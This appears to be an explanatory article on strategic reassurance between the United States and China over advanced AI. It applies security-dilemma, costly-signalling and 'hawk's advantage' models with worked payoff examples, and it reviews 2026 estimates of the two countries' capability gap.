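# Strategic reassurance and engagement between rival powers over advanced AI

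## Distrust between rivals and the contest over advanced AI

Strategic reassurance is the attempt to convince a rival, by words or acts, that one will not exploit the rival's restraint. States usually attempt it through engagement, meaning sustained talks, exchanges and agreements. In the twentieth century they tried it over navies, nuclear missiles and biological weapons. In the 2020s the United States and China have begun to do so over artificial intelligence (AI), which the Trump administration's official texts call super intelligence (SI). Both governments see the technology as a strategic advantage, and both face the risk that an autonomous system causes a crisis neither intended, as the US broadcaster VOA reported after the two countries' summit of September 2026. Whether these talks can slow the race between them depends on why rivals distrust each other.

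### The security dilemma

No authority stands above states to enforce the promises they make to each other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained how this can push even peaceful states into an arms race. Many of the things a state does to protect itself, he argued, make other states less secure. This is the security dilemma, in which two states both arm because each feels threatened by the other's defences, although neither wants war. For example, a fleet built to protect a state's shipping can also raid its neighbours' coasts. Before 1914, Britain complained that the new German navy could only be a weapon against it, and often overlooked that its own navy already threatened German trade and colonies.

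The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose the government of country A hears that laboratories in country B are close to a model that finds software flaws faster than any human team. A does not want to attack anyone, but it does not want to be defenceless, so it gives its laboratories more money and chips and lets them shorten their safety tests. B's intelligence service can see the spending but not the motive, so B speeds up too. A year later, both have spent more and tested less, and each can cite the other's programme as proof that it was right to hurry.

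Jervis compared the situation to Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well; if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers stag, yet a hunter who doubts the others will go for the rabbit. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, turn this into a small game. Each state either holds back or races. A trustworthy state (they call it "normal") likes mutual restraint best, while an untrustworthy one races whatever the other does. With numbers chosen here for illustration, the results for a trustworthy state are these:

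| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 1 | −2 |
| **It races** | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the state puts the chance that its rival is untrustworthy at 10%, and expects a trustworthy rival to hold back. Holding back is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 on average, and racing is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45, so the state holds back. If it puts the chance at 40%, holding back is worth −0.2 and racing 0.3, so it races. A rival with the same doubts races too. Even if both are trustworthy, each then gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got if both had held back.

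Planners can overlook the possibility that both sides hold back. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would follow if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did. He concluded in favour of building.

The result in the example depends heavily on the −2, and Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme believed that the country's margin of safety was large enough even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time, while supporters thought that a Soviet lead meant almost certain catastrophe. In AI, the corresponding fear is of a decisive lead, an advantage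 so large that the state behind could no longer catch up or defend itself. The more a government believes such a lead is possible, the worse it will rate the outcome of being exploited, and the less doubt about its rival it will need to start racing.

Jervis listed several ways governments can encourage mutual restraint. They can reduce the harm from being exploited, reduce the gains from exploiting others, increase the gains when both sides hold back, or raise each side's expectation that the other will do so. Reassurance aims to raise that expectation. Its effect is limited because, as Jervis also noted, leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a sincere promise may not outlast the government that made it.

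### Fear or ambition?

The discussion so far has assumed that both states are trustworthy but that neither can know this about the other. Scholars call this view of rivalry the spiral model. Each side arms out of fear, sees the other's arming as hostile, and arms further. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser wrote that the security dilemma gives the model its rational foundation, since states that seek only security can still end up in competition and at war. Where the model holds, reassurance helps because it reduces the fear that drives the arms race, while threats increase that fear.

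The deterrence model, by contrast, assumes that one side wants gains at the other's expense and that only the prospect of retaliation or failure holds it back. That side sees an offer of restraint as an opportunity, so it will accept what the offer gives and press for more.

Much of the later dispute over AI is about whether the spiral model or the deterrence model applies, and the same events fit both. For example, the US restricts the AI chips that firms may sell to China. Under the spiral model, these export controls would convince Beijing that Washington means to keep China down, and so speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Under the deterrence model, they deny an ambitious rival the means to get ahead. When China invests heavily in its own chips, believers in either model feel confirmed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe the same pattern over Taiwan. At a conference in 2022,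 the American and Chinese defence ministers each declared that his own side was keeping to the status quo and that the other was changing it.

Andrew Kydd, who worked out the spiral model mathematically, concluded that tragic spirals, in which fear alone drives states that want only security into conflict, probably make up a small share of actual conflicts, and a smaller one as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky object that his result comes from a game played only once. In their repeated version, one state may misread a peaceful act as hostile and retaliate, and the other, not knowing that it was misread, takes the retaliation for aggression. Such conflicts can occur with substantial probability even when misreadings are very rare. This matters for AI because much of the work happens inside private laboratories and neither government can be sure what the other has noticed. The objection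 does not settle whether the present rivalry is a spiral. A government can also arm from fear in one field while seeking gains in another, in which case neither model fits the whole rivalry.

### Six names for one sale

Arguments about rivals often go wrong because people use one word for several policies. It helps to take a single act and ask when it would count as each policy. Suppose a state with the best AI chips lets its firms sell a large batch of them to its main rival.

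| Term | Meaning | When the chip sale would count |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | Words or acts meant to convince a rival that one will not exploit its restraint | The seller gives up an advantage to show that it does not mean to keep the buyer weak |
| Engagement | Sustained talks, exchanges and agreements with a rival, whatever their effect on trust | The sale is part of a regular trade, with licences and meetings that both sides expect to continue |
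| Rapprochement | The establishment of working relations between former or continuing rivals, short of friendship | The sale helps to open relations where there were hardly any |
| Détente | An easing of tension between states that remain rivals | Both governments are relaxing several quarrels at once, and the ban on chips is one of them |
| Appeasement | Giving in to a rival's demand in the hope that it will then be satisfied | The buyer demanded the chips under threat, and the seller hopes for quiet |
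| Deterrence | Keeping a rival from acting by making it expect retaliation or failure | The sale alone does not count; a threat to stop further sales after an attack does |

A single shipment can fit more than one of these descriptions, or none, since the seller may simply want the money. Reassurance differs from appeasement mostly in the seller's purpose and the buyer's aims, neither of which outsiders can observe directly. "Appeasement" has also been a term of abuse since the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia and he occupied most of the rest the following March. A critic who calls a chip sale appeasement has already decided that the deterrence model fits the buyer.

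### Hawks and doves

A hawk is a leader known for preferring confrontation and pressure, and a dove is one known for preferring diplomacy and compromise. These are reputations, so a hawk can still want peace and may be trustworthy in the sense of the game above, and a dove can break a promise. Game theorists also use the words for single moves. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, "hawkish" describes the aggressive action, which a well-meaning state will also take when it is frightened.

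Calling a state hawkish towards a rival means that its successive governments have mostly chosen pressure over compromise, and that the laws, parties and agencies behind those choices are likely to outlast the current leader. A dovish leader can therefore take office in a hawkish state. The rival then has to consider both the leader's record and the state's, which may conflict.

### What the two powers compete for, and how close they are

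The United States and China compete over frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, and over what it takes to build and use them. Each country leads in different areas. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion in China, while China led in patents, publications, industrial robots and energy infrastructure. The United States is also ahead in compute, the processing power needed to train and run the models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (27 November 2026) reports that the coming AI chip from the Chinese firm Huawei has half the memory of the newest one from Nvidia, the leading American maker, and moves data in and out of that memory at about a fifth of the speed.

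The United States and China are closer in model capability than in funding or chips. The research institute Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's test centre for AI, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

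Other figures from 2026 were lower, but they compared different things. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten in 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. NDTV did not mention which skills the institute had tested, but The Decoder cites the same range in a report on cyber capabilities.

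The newest measurement of the gap in months is also for cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from November 2026, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware wrongly treats this as a gap in general intelligence, and its headline figure of nine months is a projection of what the gap might be under tighter controls.

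In late November, the latest scores on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability were 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A month earlier, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) had reported the same Chinese model only three points behind the leader. The gap widened because Artificial Analysis had changed its method and stronger American models had come out. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a gap of 81.1 to 83.4 in October on a collection of tests called LiveBench.

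Even a lag stated in months depends on how it is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that scores jump from one model release to the next, so the follower's score rarely matches any of the leader's earlier models exactly. If the leader released a model scoring 60 in January and one scoring 70 in July, and the follower reaches 65 in October, the follower is three months behind the July model and nine months behind the January model. Drawing a straight line between the leader's two scores gives a lag of about six months.

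The choice of test affects the measured gap at least as much. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He suspects that Chinese laboratories tune their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to. The gap between open-weight and closed models also differs somewhat from the gap between China and America, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. All these figures cover only models that outsiders can test, and they leave out what laboratories keep private, how well armies and industries use the models, and whether the trailing country will have enough chips to keep up next year.

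With these reservations, a general American lead of roughly six to ten months at the end of 2026 fits the evidence better than the near-parity that a 3% difference suggests. The estimate is loose, and rankings change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) noted that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September.

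A lead of this size is awkward for both sides. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said on a panel covered by VOA that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. In Washington, the lead has become a condition for restraint. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their development only by as much as they are ahead of China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she infers from current policy that the implicit one is "the larger, the better". Each month added to the lead gives Beijing another reason to hurry, as Jervis's dilemma would predict.

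A leader on either side who wants to reduce the distrust and competition over advanced AI has to offer the rival something, and the value of that offer depends on three questions. The first is whether the rival can believe it, since a state with hostile aims could make the same promise unless keeping it required a sacrifice such a state would refuse to make. The second is whether the leader can win enough domestic support for the offer when opponents will call it appeasement. The third is whether an offer that meets both conditions would lead the two countries to compete less, or whether they would set up a hotline and compete as before.

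## What makes a conciliatory gesture believable

Suppose a government announces that it will never use its newest AI model to attack a rival's power grid. The rival would learn almost nothing from this, because a government planning such an attack would make the same announcement to catch the rival off guard. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) states the general rule that a signal is credible only if a dishonest sender would lose something by sending it. An honest sender could in principle lose nothing, but in practice most reassuring gestures have a downside for honest senders too, since they leave the sender more exposed.

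Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it requires no sacrifice. The following payoffs for a trustworthy state are simplified for illustration. They keep the outcomes in the same order as in the stag hunt described earlier but use rounder numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 1 |

Whatever this state plans to do, it wants its rival to hold back. If it holds back itself, the rival's restraint gives it 4 instead of 0. If it is frightened and has decided to race, the rival's restraint still gives it 3 instead of 1. An untrustworthy state also does better when its rival holds back. Since all these states have reason to send the same reassuring message, a rival who understands this learns nothing from it.

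*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) describes an earlier model by Baliga and Sjöström in which talk that placed no burden on the speaker could bring the probability of an arms race close to zero, provided that very few states were determined to arm regardless. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's own model, messages carry no information when sending them places no burden on the sender, but they carry some once the burden differs even slightly between honest and dishonest states.

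### How much trust restraint requires

A state that cannot see its rival's intentions has to act on the probability, *p*, that the rival is trustworthy. Suppose that a trustworthy rival would hold back and an untrustworthy one would race. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.5, which is the trust threshold, the lowest value of *p* at which holding back is at least as good as racing.

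The threshold can also be worked out directly from the table. Holding back against a rival that races loses the state 1 − 0. Holding back with a rival that does the same gains it 4 − 3. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain:

(1 − 0) / ((1 − 0) + (4 − 3)) = 0.5

If the payoff for a state whose rival exploits it is −4 instead of 0, the loss grows from 1 to 5 and the threshold rises to 5/6, or about 0.83. A government that is 70% sure of its rival would hold back in the original case but race in this one, even though the rival and the value of peace are unchanged. By the same formula, the threshold in the earlier stag hunt was 0.8.

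### A gesture that a hostile state would refuse to copy

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other, raising each other's estimates of *p*, if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applied the idea to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose gestures included troop cuts, and developed it in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

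Kydd's model has two rounds. In the first, both states simultaneously choose whether to hold back or race over part of what divides them. Each then sees what the other did, revises its estimate of the other's trustworthiness, and chooses again over the rest. Trustworthy and untrustworthy states both suffer if they hold back while the other races. But only an untrustworthy state wants to exploit its rival, so it gives up more by holding back. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give examples of acts that require a greater sacrifice from an untrustworthy state, such as cutting military spending, building mainly defensive weapons or leaving an easy conquest alone. An expansionist state needs the forces and territory it would give up, while a state that wants only security can do without most of them.

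Suppose the illustration now has two rounds, with the first carrying a share *a* of the total stakes and the second carrying 1 − *a*. An untrustworthy state gets 4 for exploiting its rival, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing and 0 if the rival exploits it. The rival holds back in the first round and will do so again only if it sees restraint.

The untrustworthy state can race at once. It then gets 4*a*, followed by 1(1 − *a*) because the rival now races too. It can instead copy the friendly gesture, get 3*a*, and exploit the rival in the second round for 4(1 − *a*). Copying gives up a little now for a larger gain later, and it pays when

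(1 − *a*)(4 − 1) > *a*(4 − 3), that is, when *a* is below 0.75.

If exploiting its rival in the last round is worth 4, a hostile state would imitate any friendly gesture that concerns less than three-quarters of everything at stake. If exploiting the rival is worth 10, the threshold rises to nine-tenths. Small early gestures prove little when the largest gain comes at the end, because a hostile state loses almost nothing by behaving well until then.

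These limits are high because the calculation assumed that the rival would certainly hold back. If an untrustworthy state is unsure of that, its limit falls, because the rival may exploit its restraint if it copies the gesture. The same risk limits what a trustworthy state will dare to offer. The next table gives both limits for the payoffs above. It assumes that both states assign the same probability to the other being trustworthy, and that in the first round trustworthy states hold back and untrustworthy ones race.

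| Chance that the rival is trustworthy | Smallest first gesture that a hostile state would not copy | Largest first gesture that a trustworthy state would dare | Smallest gesture not copied if the last prize is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% of the stakes | 100% | 82% |
| 30% | 47% | 69% | 73% |
| 20% | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| 10% | 23% | 27% | 47% |

With trust at 20%, a first gesture worth between 38% and 50% of the stakes distinguishes the two kinds of state. With trust at 10%, the gesture has to be smaller and the suitable range is only four percentage points wide, but a suitable gesture still exists. Kydd's most hopeful claim, made in 2005, is that states that want only security can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

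The last column shows what the claim depends on. When the final prize is 10 and trust is 30% or less, Kydd's condition fails because a hostile state would copy every gesture that a trustworthy state would dare to make. The hostile state can gain 9 in the last round by keeping up the pretence, while a trustworthy state can gain only 3 from lasting peace, so the hostile state will take larger risks. A heavy loss from misplaced trust also weakens the claim. If the payoff for the exploited state is −4, the range at 20% trust runs only from 12.5% to 13.6% of the stakes, and no government can measure the importance of a concession that precisely.

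When the first gesture falls outside the useful range, the outcome depends on how much the states trust each other at the start. If trust is high and the gesture is small, trustworthy and untrustworthy states both hold back at first. A trustworthy state then holds back again because of its initial trust, and an untrustworthy rival takes advantage of it. If trust is low and the gesture is small, untrustworthy states copy it some of the time, and trustworthy states respond to it only some of the time. If trust is low and the first-round stakes are high, all states race from the start.

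### Osgood's graduated steps

Long before Kydd's model, the psychologist Charles Osgood set out a practical plan for building trust, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). According to Common Dreams' *Escalation or Reconciliation* (2022), one side begins with small conciliatory moves that it announces beforehand and carries out without waiting for an agreement. If the other side responds in kind, the moves get bigger. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported his argument that the great powers had built their systems to respond to each other, so the same pattern that had driven the arms race might also reverse it.

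Conciliatory gestures fall far short of unilateral disarmament. The paper *Unilateral Initiatives* lists several conditions for them: the initiator must explain its plans clearly to the adversary, must not raise military spending on the assumption that an attack is near, and must keep each step small enough for the adversary to match. For example, a state with twenty bases near a disputed border might announce in January that it will close one of them in June. If the rival pulls back some of its own troops by the autumn, the state closes three more the following year. If the rival does nothing, the state stops, having closed only one base.

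Osgood's method limits the danger to the state that goes first, because it never risks much at once. It is less effective against a hostile rival that imitates conciliatory steps. Such a rival gives up little by matching the closure of one base, and it can go on matching until the steps become larger than it will accept. If it expects a great prize at the end, that point may come late or never. Announcing each step in advance also helps, because the rival can compare the deed with the promise and will find it harder to dismiss a closed base as a budget cut.

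Promising to answer each move in kind also has a drawback. In the illustration, a hostile state that expects its rival to match whatever it does can get 3 a round from mutual restraint instead of 1 from mutual racing, so it has good reason to cooperate. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* analyses the resulting dilemma. Strict reciprocity produces more cooperation in the short run, but because it leads even hostile states to cooperate, a rival's cooperation is weaker evidence of its intentions. If a state responds less strictly, the rival's restraint becomes better evidence, but the state loses some of the cooperation it could have had from a hostile rival. A government has to decide whether it needs the rival's cooperation now or knowledge of how the rival will behave later.

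Osgood's announcements were also meant to be public, which is not always wise. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov model two groups that meet generation after generation, each with only a blurred impression of the last encounter. A well-meaning group sends a private reassurance, which requires some sacrifice, only when that impression was alarming. If the sacrifice is too small, hostile groups copy the message, and if it is too large, nobody sends it. At a level in between, the message prevents some conflicts but does not shorten those already under way. If messages can leak, a reassurance known to have succeeded can lead to permanent peace, and one known to have failed can lead to permanent distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer private channels unless the public on both sides can be counted on to build on a single success.

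### Must states assume the worst?

Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, reject much of this. They hold that states can never be confident about each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst, since no authority will rescue a state that guesses wrong. In their view, gestures do not help because restraint leaves a state exposed. A convincing gesture is too dangerous for a state that feels threatened, even if its government is peaceful. When a state feels safe, a hostile government can make the same gesture at little risk and wait for a better moment to attack. Offensive realists doubt that the middle range in Kydd's model often exists in practice.

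Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, he granted that past conduct may be informative, but only if the same leader still has the same goals and faces the same conditions at home and abroad. He thought membership of international institutions was even weaker evidence, because nobody can force a powerful state to obey the rules it helped to write.

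*Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2016) is a reply to Rosato. The main reply to offensive realism concerns how a rational state uses evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is trustworthy, perhaps based partly on the rival leader's reputation. The rival then makes a gesture that 80% of trustworthy states would make in its position, but only 20% of untrustworthy ones. Of every 100 such rivals, 24 would be trustworthy and make the gesture, and 14 would be untrustworthy and make it. The government should therefore raise its estimate to 24 out of 38, or 63%. It could still be wrong about the rival, but ignoring the gesture would also be a mistake. Yoder and Haynes go further and call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states, because a state that ignores evidence is not reasoning well.

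Assuming the worst can also lower a state's expected payoff. With the original payoffs, a state that is 90% sure its rival will hold back can expect 3.6 from holding back and 2.8 from racing. If it plans for the worst case, it races anyway and gives up 0.8 on average to avoid a one-in-ten chance of a loss.

The reply refutes the claim that gestures can never carry information, but it is weaker against an offensive realist who says they seldom carry enough. In the example above, 63% exceeds a threshold of 50% but not one of 83%. If the payoff for the exploited state were −100, the threshold would be 101/102, or about 99%, and a government that reasoned perfectly would act much as offensive realists describe. The dispute therefore depends largely on how bad it would be to trust the wrong rival, and in AI that depends on whether a decisive lead is possible.

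Yoder's 2026 article explains why reassurance is harder than making a threat believable, though it does not call reassurance impossible. A state that is willing to fight can often show it through acts that would hurt only a state that was bluffing. To show that it is peaceful, a state usually has to make itself more vulnerable, and its reluctance to do so makes it easier for a hostile state to pass as peaceful. Shifts in power add to the difficulty, because a rising state may behave well only until it is strong enough to stop.

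The rival may also be unsure what a gesture shows about a state's wider aims. If a state signs a limit on missiles in one region, it may have peaceful aims everywhere, or it may not care about that region. A hostile state will encourage the rival to see its concessions as signs of broadly peaceful aims, and explain its aggressive acts as disputes over issues that do not matter to the rival. States making threats have less reason to mislead rivals about which issues they care about, since they want concessions on the ones that matter most to them.

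### Kydd's model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, at Purdue University. In each game, a computer paired two players at random and made each of them either "benign" (trustworthy) or "hostile" (untrustworthy). Players knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds.

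In the second round, a benign player got $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for exploiting the partner, $0.33 when both defected and nothing when the partner exploited it. A hostile player got $1 for exploiting the partner and $0.67 for mutual cooperation. These amounts give a trust threshold of 0.5, as in the original illustration. The first round used the same payoffs multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2. Between the rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type and stated how confident they were. They earned $0.50 for a correct guess. The 18 sessions produced 8,046 observations.

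The results were in the direction that Kydd's model implies. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves in it, so cooperation was weak evidence that a player was benign. That share rose to nearly 85% when the first round was worth twice the second. Players trusted a cooperative partner more when the first round had higher stakes, but benign players were also less willing to cooperate in it. As a result, pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the stakes of the first had been intermediate.

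Players cooperated far less than the model implies. Under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, all benign pairs should have cooperated in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40%, when the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second. At the highest level of trust, the best rate was 54%. At the lowest level, 60% to 80% of benign pairs ended in conflict even at middling stakes. Initial trust mattered a good deal, contrary to Kydd's claim that reassurance is possible however little trust there is. The model does imply, though, that the range of suitable gestures narrows as trust falls, so a player can more easily miss it.

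Many benign players were too cautious. They defected 43.4% of the time when cooperating in the first round was the better bet, given how the other participants actually behaved. In one such situation, with high trust and a first round worth 0.6 times the second, cooperating earned $0.91 on average and defecting earned $0.65. Risk aversion may explain part of this, but the cautious players also judged their partners less accurately. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their estimate that the partner was benign by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a disposition some people have, not something the international system forces on everyone.

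These percentages are not a reliable guide to how governments would behave. The students played for small sums against changing partners, could not talk to them, and knew the exact odds. Leaders have far more to lose and have to guess the odds. They also have advisers and more time, and Yoder and Haynes accept that leaders may come closer to the model's predictions. The experimenters had also chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, after trials with low trust alone had produced much less of it than the model implied. The finding that middling stakes work best is more likely to hold outside the laboratory than any particular success rate.

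### When neither side is sure what the other believes

In Kydd's model, states know how their payoffs work and are uncertain only about each other's aims. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) instead models uncertainty about military technology. Two governments may both be peaceful, but each has only its own estimate of how much the technology favours attack over defence, and that estimate may be slightly wrong. Each does best by racing if the technology favours attack, whatever the other does, but if it favours defence, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

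Even a tiny margin of error in governments' estimates of whether attack or defence has the advantage can make cooperation impossible. A government whose estimate clearly favours attack will race. A government whose estimate is slightly more favourable to defence thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be less favourable than its own as more, and a rival with a less favourable estimate will race. It can therefore be at most 50% sure that the rival will hold back. If it needs to be 83% sure before it holds back itself, it will race too. The same reasoning then applies to a government with a slightly more favourable estimate, and so on, so no government holds back, however strongly its own estimate favours defence.

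Each government may even be certain that defence has the advantage and that the other is certain of it too. The doubt then lies further along the chain of beliefs, in what each thinks the other believes about its own beliefs. Acharya and Ramsay treat this endless chain as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their counterparts see them, not as a description of how leaders reason. This form of the argument requires a trust threshold above 0.5, so it applies to the illustration with a loss of −4 but not to the original one.

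Acharya and Ramsay then let the governments talk before they act. If only one government speaks, choosing from a finite number of messages, talk changes nothing. If both speak but each has only two possible messages, talk still fails when the trust threshold is high enough, and they calculate that any threshold above 87.5% is. Talk fails for the same reason that cheap talk is weak in general, which is that even a government bent on racing wants its rival to hold back. Acharya and Ramsay could not prove that every form of talk fails, and they warn against reading their results as an unqualified endorsement of offensive realism. They think the model fits the outbreak of the First World War, when governments were unsure how much an attacker would gain, better than that of the Second, which began with a dissatisfied Germany.

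Yoder and Haynes also left costly gestures out of their model and suspect that these would often work, so, as they point out, their results do not refute Kydd's. But the results do change what reassurance has to accomplish. A government may already have convinced its rival that it is peaceful and still face a race, because the rival is unsure whether the government is also calm and whether the government knows that the rival is calm. Another declaration of good intentions would do little to resolve those doubts. A joint measurement should do more, because the trouble begins with each side relying on a private estimate, and measuring together lets each side know what the other has seen.

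## Why a hawk can sell an agreement at home

A leader usually needs other people's support to close a base, cut an arsenal or let a rival's inspectors into a laboratory. In the United States, a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and opponents of a president who tries to reassure a rival can say that the rival has fooled him. According to the "hawk's advantage" argument, a leader known for toughness meets less of this opposition than one known for compromise. The usual example is Richard Nixon, a fervent anti-communist whose 1972 visit to communist China was popular with American voters.

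### Advice against one's own leaning

Leaders know more than voters about the rival because they have specialist advisers and secret reports, while most citizens have little reason to find out how an inspection system works. But voters do know whether a leader is a hawk or a dove, and a recommendation is more informative when it goes against the adviser's own leaning, so a hawk's support for an agreement tells them more than a dove's. Similarly, a patient can learn more from a surgeon who advises against an operation than from one who recommends it. The political scientist Randall Calvert analysed this kind of biased advice in 1985, and *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) traces the hawk's advantage to his work.

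*When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi 1998) turns the idea into a model of elections, in which a governing party's chances can improve as its proposal becomes less typical of it. *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter 1998) distinguishes disputes about information from disputes about values. A disagreement over a missile treaty is about information if people disagree because they do not know whether the rival would cheat, and they could all agree once they knew. A disagreement over whether a democracy should deal with a dictatorship at all is about values, and no fact will settle it. In this account, politicians know which kind of dispute they face, but voters do not. When a right-wing president proposes what the left has long wanted, voters can infer that he has learned something about the facts, because his values alone would lead him to oppose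 it.

The effect can be large. Suppose voters think that an agreement with the rival has a 0.4 chance of being good for the country. A hawk would propose a good agreement with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1. A dove would propose a good one with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.7. In 100 such situations, voters would see these proposals:

| | Under a hawk | Under a dove |
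|---|---|---|
| Good agreements proposed (of 40) | 36 | 38 |
| Bad agreements proposed (of 60) | 6 | 42 |
| Chance that a proposed agreement is good | 0.86 | 0.48 |

If voters support an agreement only when it is more likely to be good than bad, they will support the hawk's and reject the dove's. This is almost entirely because the hawk seldom proposes bad agreements. The hawk in this example is not a better negotiator, and misses four good agreements while the dove misses two.

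It also depends on voters knowing which kind of leader they have. If they thought their president was equally likely to be a hawk or a dove, they would put the chance that a proposed agreement was good at 0.61, whichever the president actually was. Many people may not think in these terms. When YouGov asked Americans whether they were hawks or doves on foreign policy, 31% chose dove, 20% chose hawk and about half were unsure, although the question did not define the words.

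A more extreme hawk is more believable but less useful. Suppose he would propose a good agreement with probability 0.3 and a bad one with probability 0.02. Voters would then be 91% sure that any agreement he proposed was good, but he would propose only 12 of the 40 good ones.

### Why large changes suit unlikely leaders

In the 1995 version of their paper, Cukierman and Tommasi also let proposals vary in size. Only the governing party can observe the outside circumstances that would change what everyone wants if they knew about them. The party's position shifts with these circumstances and with its internal politics, and voters cannot fully tell the two causes apart.

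Suppose a hawkish party normally wants to cut no missiles, a dovish party wants to cut 30% of them and the typical voter wants to cut 10%. Voters think circumstances and party politics vary equally, and each party simply proposes what it wants. If the hawkish party proposes a 30% cut, voters attribute half of this 30-point change to circumstances, and their preferred cut rises from 10% to 25%. If the dovish party proposes the same cut, voters still prefer 10%, because that party normally wants a 30% cut.

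Applied to peace, the model implies that small conciliatory steps are more likely to come from doves and very large ones from hawks. Cukierman and Tommasi expect such reversals mainly when the required change is large and rare, when leaders need majority support for it, and when its results lie so far in the future that voters have to judge it by who proposed it. They give Margaret Thatcher's privatisations, which her party already favoured, as an example of a large change that did not need an unlikely leader.

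### When a hawk prefers the rivalry

A hawk who could sell an agreement may still not want one. Kenneth Schultz's *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005) models a government that decides whether to risk cooperating with a rival of uncertain aims and then faces an election. Voters are also unsure how extreme their own leader is. A hawk will start cooperating if the rival seems likely enough to reciprocate, and a moderate hawk has a further reason to, because cooperating shows voters he is not a warmonger. Goldfien describes this as a move towards the median voter. Some doves, conversely, take tougher positions than they would like so that opponents cannot call them soft.

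Cooperation should also last longer when a hawk begins it. If it goes well, the hawk is more likely to win re-election and continue it. If he loses anyway, his dovish successor will probably want to continue it too. A dove who begins cooperation may lose office to a hawk who wants to end it, and a rival that expects this has less reason to show restraint in the meantime.

However, a hawkish party may owe its popularity to the rivalry. Suppose a hawkish president expects to win 54% of the vote if the rivalry stays the main issue. If he makes peace, the main issue will become the economy, on which voters prefer the other party, and his share will fall to 49%. Even if proving himself a moderate raises that to 52%, he does better by keeping the rivalry going. If he expected only 47% with the rivalry, the same agreement would help him win. A hawk is therefore most likely to make peace when toughness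 alone will not get him re-elected, and that may not be when the rival is most trustworthy.

### The hawk's advantage in survey experiments

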